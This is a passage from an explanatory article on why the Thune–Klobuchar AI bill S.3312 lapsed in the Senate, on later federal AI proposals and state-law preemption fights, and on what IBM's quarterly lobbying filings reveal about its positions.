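On the day of the committee vote, Thune asked the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to bring the bill to the floor "as soon as possible" (Senator John Thune's office, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). Mintz thought passage of the ten bills unlikely in an election year, though Schumer had spoken of openings in September and December. DLA Piper suggested that parts of them might be attached as amendments to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes.

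Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, did not formally report S.3312 until 18 December, and she did so without a written report. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar, the list of measures ready for the floor, as No. 723. There is no record of a floor vote, and the bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

The Take It Down Act, written by Cruz and Klobuchar, moved faster. It would make it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, and require platforms to remove them when a victim asks. The committee approved it in the same session, along with more than 20 other bills in a single block. On 3 December, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, the Senate took the bill from the committee by unanimous consent, accepted a new text that Schumer offered on Cruz's behalf, and passed it by voice vote. The House did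 not act in time, but Congress passed a new version in 2025 and President Trump signed it that May.

The Senate did not wait for Cantwell's report on the Take It Down Act, so her delay does not explain why S.3312 lapsed. Cruz's position is a better explanation. Unanimous consent fails if a single senator objects, and Cruz had tried to cut back S.3312, while he was the lead sponsor of the Take It Down Act, which he had called "a tailored solution to a real problem". No document shows that he blocked S.3312 in December, or that Schumer ever tried to bring it up. But S.3312 would probably have needed several days of debate, which a Senate with a few weeks left was unlikely to spend on it. The November election may have mattered too. Republicans had won the Senate and chosen Thune to lead it, so he had less reason to accept a hurried compromise.

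### Since Thune became majority leader

Thune gained control of the floor schedule in January 2025, but S.3312 does not appear to have been reintroduced. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, announced on 26 February 2026 that another bill from the July session had been.

Thune and Klobuchar planned to work together on AI again. On 30 July 2026, Klobuchar said the two would advance a bill on the risks of AI "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Two proposals surfaced in the Senate that September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Ten days later, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose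 more* (Gold, 2026) reported a disclosure measure that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. It is unclear whether either was the bill Klobuchar had in mind.

The draft Stan described would give the government a power over releases that neither version of S.3312 included. Neither version had a category for frontier models (the most capable ones).

By 2026, Thune was talking about those models, and he said "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). President Trump disagreed, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among members. A week later, Thune said that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

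## What IBM's lobbying reports show, and what it sought after the bill lapsed

IBM continued to lobby on S.3312 after endorsing it. A firm lobbying for IBM listed the bill in its report for the fourth quarter of 2023, and IBM listed it in its own reports for the third and fourth quarters of 2024. The filings do not show what the lobbyists asked for.

### What the form asks

Federal law requires companies that employ lobbyists, and firms that lobby for clients, to report to Congress every quarter. The form is divided into broad subjects such as technology, tax and trade. Under each subject, the filer lists the bills and issues it lobbied on, the parts of government it contacted and the lobbyists involved. The filer gives one total for the whole quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. This total is what the company spent on lobbying or what the client paid the lobbying firm.

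The form has no space for a filer's position on a bill, so companies that support it, oppose it or want one definition changed can all write the same line. Filers also do not have to report how much they spent on each bill. They list contacts by subject rather than by bill, so a reader cannot tell whether an IBM lobbyist who went to the Treasury discussed S.3312 or quantum computing.

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that republishes the filings, also warns that some organisations' totals include costs that do not belong there, such as lobbying state governments. IBM says its federal reports include the time and expenses of staff who do grassroots lobbying. The company also invites its senior executives from the states to Washington at least once a year for two days of briefings and meetings with members of Congress. A company's total should already include its payments to outside firms,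 so adding a firm's fee to IBM's figure would count the fee twice.

Testimony at a public hearing does not count as a lobbying contact, so IBM did not have to report Montgomery's appearance in May 2023 or her colleague David Cox's before a Senate Banking subcommittee on 30 July 2025.

IBM's lobbying filings are a little more informative than most because the company requires its government affairs department to approve all lobbying in advance. Its lobbyists therefore should not have been working on S.3312 without the company's knowledge. IBM also has no political action committee and bans political contributions, so there are no campaign donations to compare with the filings.

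### S.3312 in the filings

The table lists seven filings from before, during and after the bill's time in Congress. The amounts for Kamins Consulting, a lobbying firm, are its fees from IBM, while those for IBM are its spending on all federal lobbying.

| Quarter | Filer | Amount | Names S.3312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | Kamins Consulting | $50,000 | No |
| Q4 2023 | Kamins Consulting | $50,000 | Yes |
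| Q1 2024 | Kamins Consulting | $50,000 | Yes |
| Q3 2024 | IBM | $940,000 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | IBM | $1.1 million | Yes |
| Q1 2025 | IBM | $1.04 million | No |
| Q2 2025 | IBM | $1.22 million | No |

Kamins Consulting could not have named S.3312 in the third quarter of 2023, because the bill had no number until Thune and Klobuchar introduced it in November. Filings on ProPublica show that the firm had reported lobbying on "legislative proposals related to AI" since at least 2019, a phrase broad enough to cover the draft that Montgomery praised in July 2023. IBM may therefore have begun working on the bill before the new entry named it.

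The firm's fee doesn't indicate how much IBM cared about the bill, because IBM paid the firm $50,000 every quarter from at least mid-2019, regardless of what was before Congress. The firm listed S.3312 in its trade entry, next to US–China policy, so a search of only the technology entries would have missed it.

IBM's lobbying spending fell as the bill advanced. It spent $2 million in the second quarter of 2024, Axios (2024) reported in July, and $940,000 in the third quarter, when the committee rewrote and approved S.3312 (Axios, 2024). That total also covered lobbying on tax, trade, immigration and defence, and the bill was probably a small part of it.

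Montgomery signed IBM's *Lobbying Report* (2024) for the third quarter on 21 October. It lists 12 lobbyists under technology, including Ryan Hagemann, who had co-written the 2020 paper on precision regulation. Montgomery and Hagemann had both made IBM's public case for rules like the bill's. The lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress and 13 executive bodies, including NIST and the Commerce Department, which would have written and enforced the bill's standards. A second outside firm, Mehlman Consulting, joined them under a *Lobbying Registration* that took effect on 1 July 2024 and listed AI among its subjects.

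Given Cohn's statement, these entries most likely reflect support for the bill, but IBM may well have wanted changes too. July 2024 was the last month in which a company could influence the replacement text before the committee voted. That text eased the requirements for banks, which are IBM customers, and added duties for companies that both build and run AI systems, as IBM does. IBM could have lobbied for the first change, against the second, or on neither.

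### The bills listed beside it

IBM named ten AI bills under technology in the third quarter of 2024, counting matching House and Senate versions once. Axios described two of them, the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, as the AI bills most likely to advance before the end of the year, and found them in several companies' filings. The CREATE AI Act would have directed two agencies to set up and oversee a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, according to American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker*. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given NIST's AI Safety Institute a basis in law and promoted voluntary standards.

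IBM also lobbied on the 2025 budget for both the institute and the research resource. Its AI agenda therefore went beyond S.3312 and included a good deal of public research spending, which a technology company has obvious reasons to favour.

By the next quarter IBM had cut the list to four bills. IBM's *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed on 21 January 2025, no longer included the bills on election deepfakes, fake intimate images and AI education. It still listed the CREATE AI Act, the Future of AI Innovation Act and S.3312, along with a new entry, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, a House bill to create an AI centre at NIST. Of the four, only S.3312 would have put binding duties on companies across many industries. IBM had no need to keep it on the shorter list, especially when most observers expected other bills to move first.

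That is weak evidence of continuing interest, because companies tend to copy their lists from one quarter to the next. In April 2026, for example, IBM was still listing an AI chip export rule that the Commerce Department had said in May 2025 it would rescind.

### After the bill lapsed

IBM's next report, for the first quarter of 2025, no longer listed S.3312, the CREATE AI Act or the Future of AI Innovation Act, according to Quiver Quantitative, a financial data company that reproduced the report's list of issues. All three bills had lapsed on 3 January with the old Congress, so their removal does not show that IBM had changed its mind about them.

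IBM did keep listing some other lapsed bills. It listed a 2024 tax bill under its old number and the National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act without a number, apparently while it waited for someone to reintroduce the act. IBM could have listed S.3312 the same way if it had been pressing Thune, by then majority leader, to revive the bill. It probably was not pressing hard, though its general entries on "AI regulatory guidance" and "AI bias" could have covered a few conversations about it.

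IBM soon dropped those general entries too. Its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the second quarter, signed on 21 July by Mike Harney, reduced a long list of AI topics under technology to the words "Artificial Intelligence" and a few specific items, including the chip export rule and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, on which S.3312 had drawn. The budget entry no longer listed funding for the AI Safety Institute.

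In the same report, IBM also shortened its entries on tax, trade and labour and left out education altogether, which suggests that it had changed how it fills in the form rather than backed away from supporting regulation. IBM's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, signed in January, has almost the same wording on AI, as does IBM's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026. Both mention the NIST framework and list Hagemann among the lobbyists, but neither names a general bill on AI regulation.

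IBM's own reports also cover only part of the lobbying done for it. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted 41 people who reported lobbying on AI for IBM or its subsidiary Red Hat in 2025, compared with 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta. IBM listed only five lobbyists under technology in the second quarter and four in the fourth, so most of the 41 probably worked for outside firms or Red Hat.

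Tanglis and O'Grady wrote their study for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules. They found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists reported working on AI in 2025, and they blame the surge for holding back federal regulation. S.3312 complicates that argument because their method would count an IBM lobbyist urging senators to pass the bill the same way as one urging them to reject it.

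### Overriding state law

The largest fight over AI law in Congress in 2025 was about whether to override state AI laws. Neither version of S.3312 had a clause that would do this, so state rules would have stood unless a court found that they conflicted with the federal ones.

IBM had endorsed the bill without such a clause, but the omission became more burdensome for companies while the bill was pending. In May 2024 Colorado enacted a law on high-risk AI, covering uses such as hiring, lending and housing. As passed, it would have required a Denver employer that screened applicants with AI to carry out an impact assessment. If S.3312 had also passed, the same employer could have had to send the Commerce Department a transparency report on the same software, under different definitions and deadlines. IBM, as the supplier, might have had to prepare two sets of documents.

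In 2025 Republicans tried to block state AI laws without first passing federal rules to replace them. The House put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into H.R. 1, the year's main tax and spending bill. Cruz pushed a version in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Tanglis and O'Grady describe the order as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one relied on measures such as Justice Department lawsuits.

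IBM's report for April to June 2025 covers the first attempt, when the House passed the ban and senators were arguing over it. The report lists H.R. 1 only under tax, and specifies the bill's "tax provisions". By law, filers are supposed to give bill numbers wherever practicable, so if IBM's own lobbyists had worked on the ban, H.R. 1 should also have appeared under technology. They may have left the matter to others, or IBM may have thought the entry "Artificial Intelligence" was enough.

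IBM's lobbying reports also don't show what the company thought of the executive order. In the quarter when Trump signed it, IBM reported contacting the White House about technology, and named the chip export rule but not the order. This omission makes it less likely that IBM lobbied heavily on the order.

Trade associations can lobby on such questions without their members taking a public side. When Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, TechNet, an association of technology executives, welcomed it as a way towards national rules that would avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". Its president, Linda Moore, did not go as far as endorsing the text. She spoke for TechNet and did not mention IBM, so her statement is not evidence of IBM's view, even though Montgomery had made a similar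 request in 2023.

Some IBM shareholders have wanted to know more about this kind of indirect influence. ICCR, a coalition of investors, lists a resolution that asked the company for a yearly report on its direct and indirect lobbying. The resolution won 18.9% of the vote.

Whether IBM's later lobbying continued its 2023 position depends partly on what would accompany an override. In 2023, Montgomery had asked for an override together with impact assessments and disclosure by developers. S.3312 included a good part of those duties but no override, and the 2025 ban included only an override. A company that still wanted everything Montgomery had requested would have found both incomplete and had most reason to support a bill that combined an override with those duties.

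The filings are consistent with that position, since IBM listed the NIST framework throughout and never reported lobbying for the ban by name. They are about as consistent with IBM quietly changing its priorities. After 2024, the AI measures IBM named dealt with chip exports, remote access to computing, and digital copies of people's voices and faces. None would have required a bank or an employer to account for how it uses AI, the kind of rule IBM had praised in November 2023. But Thune and Klobuchar had not reintroduced their bill, so IBM had no new version to list.
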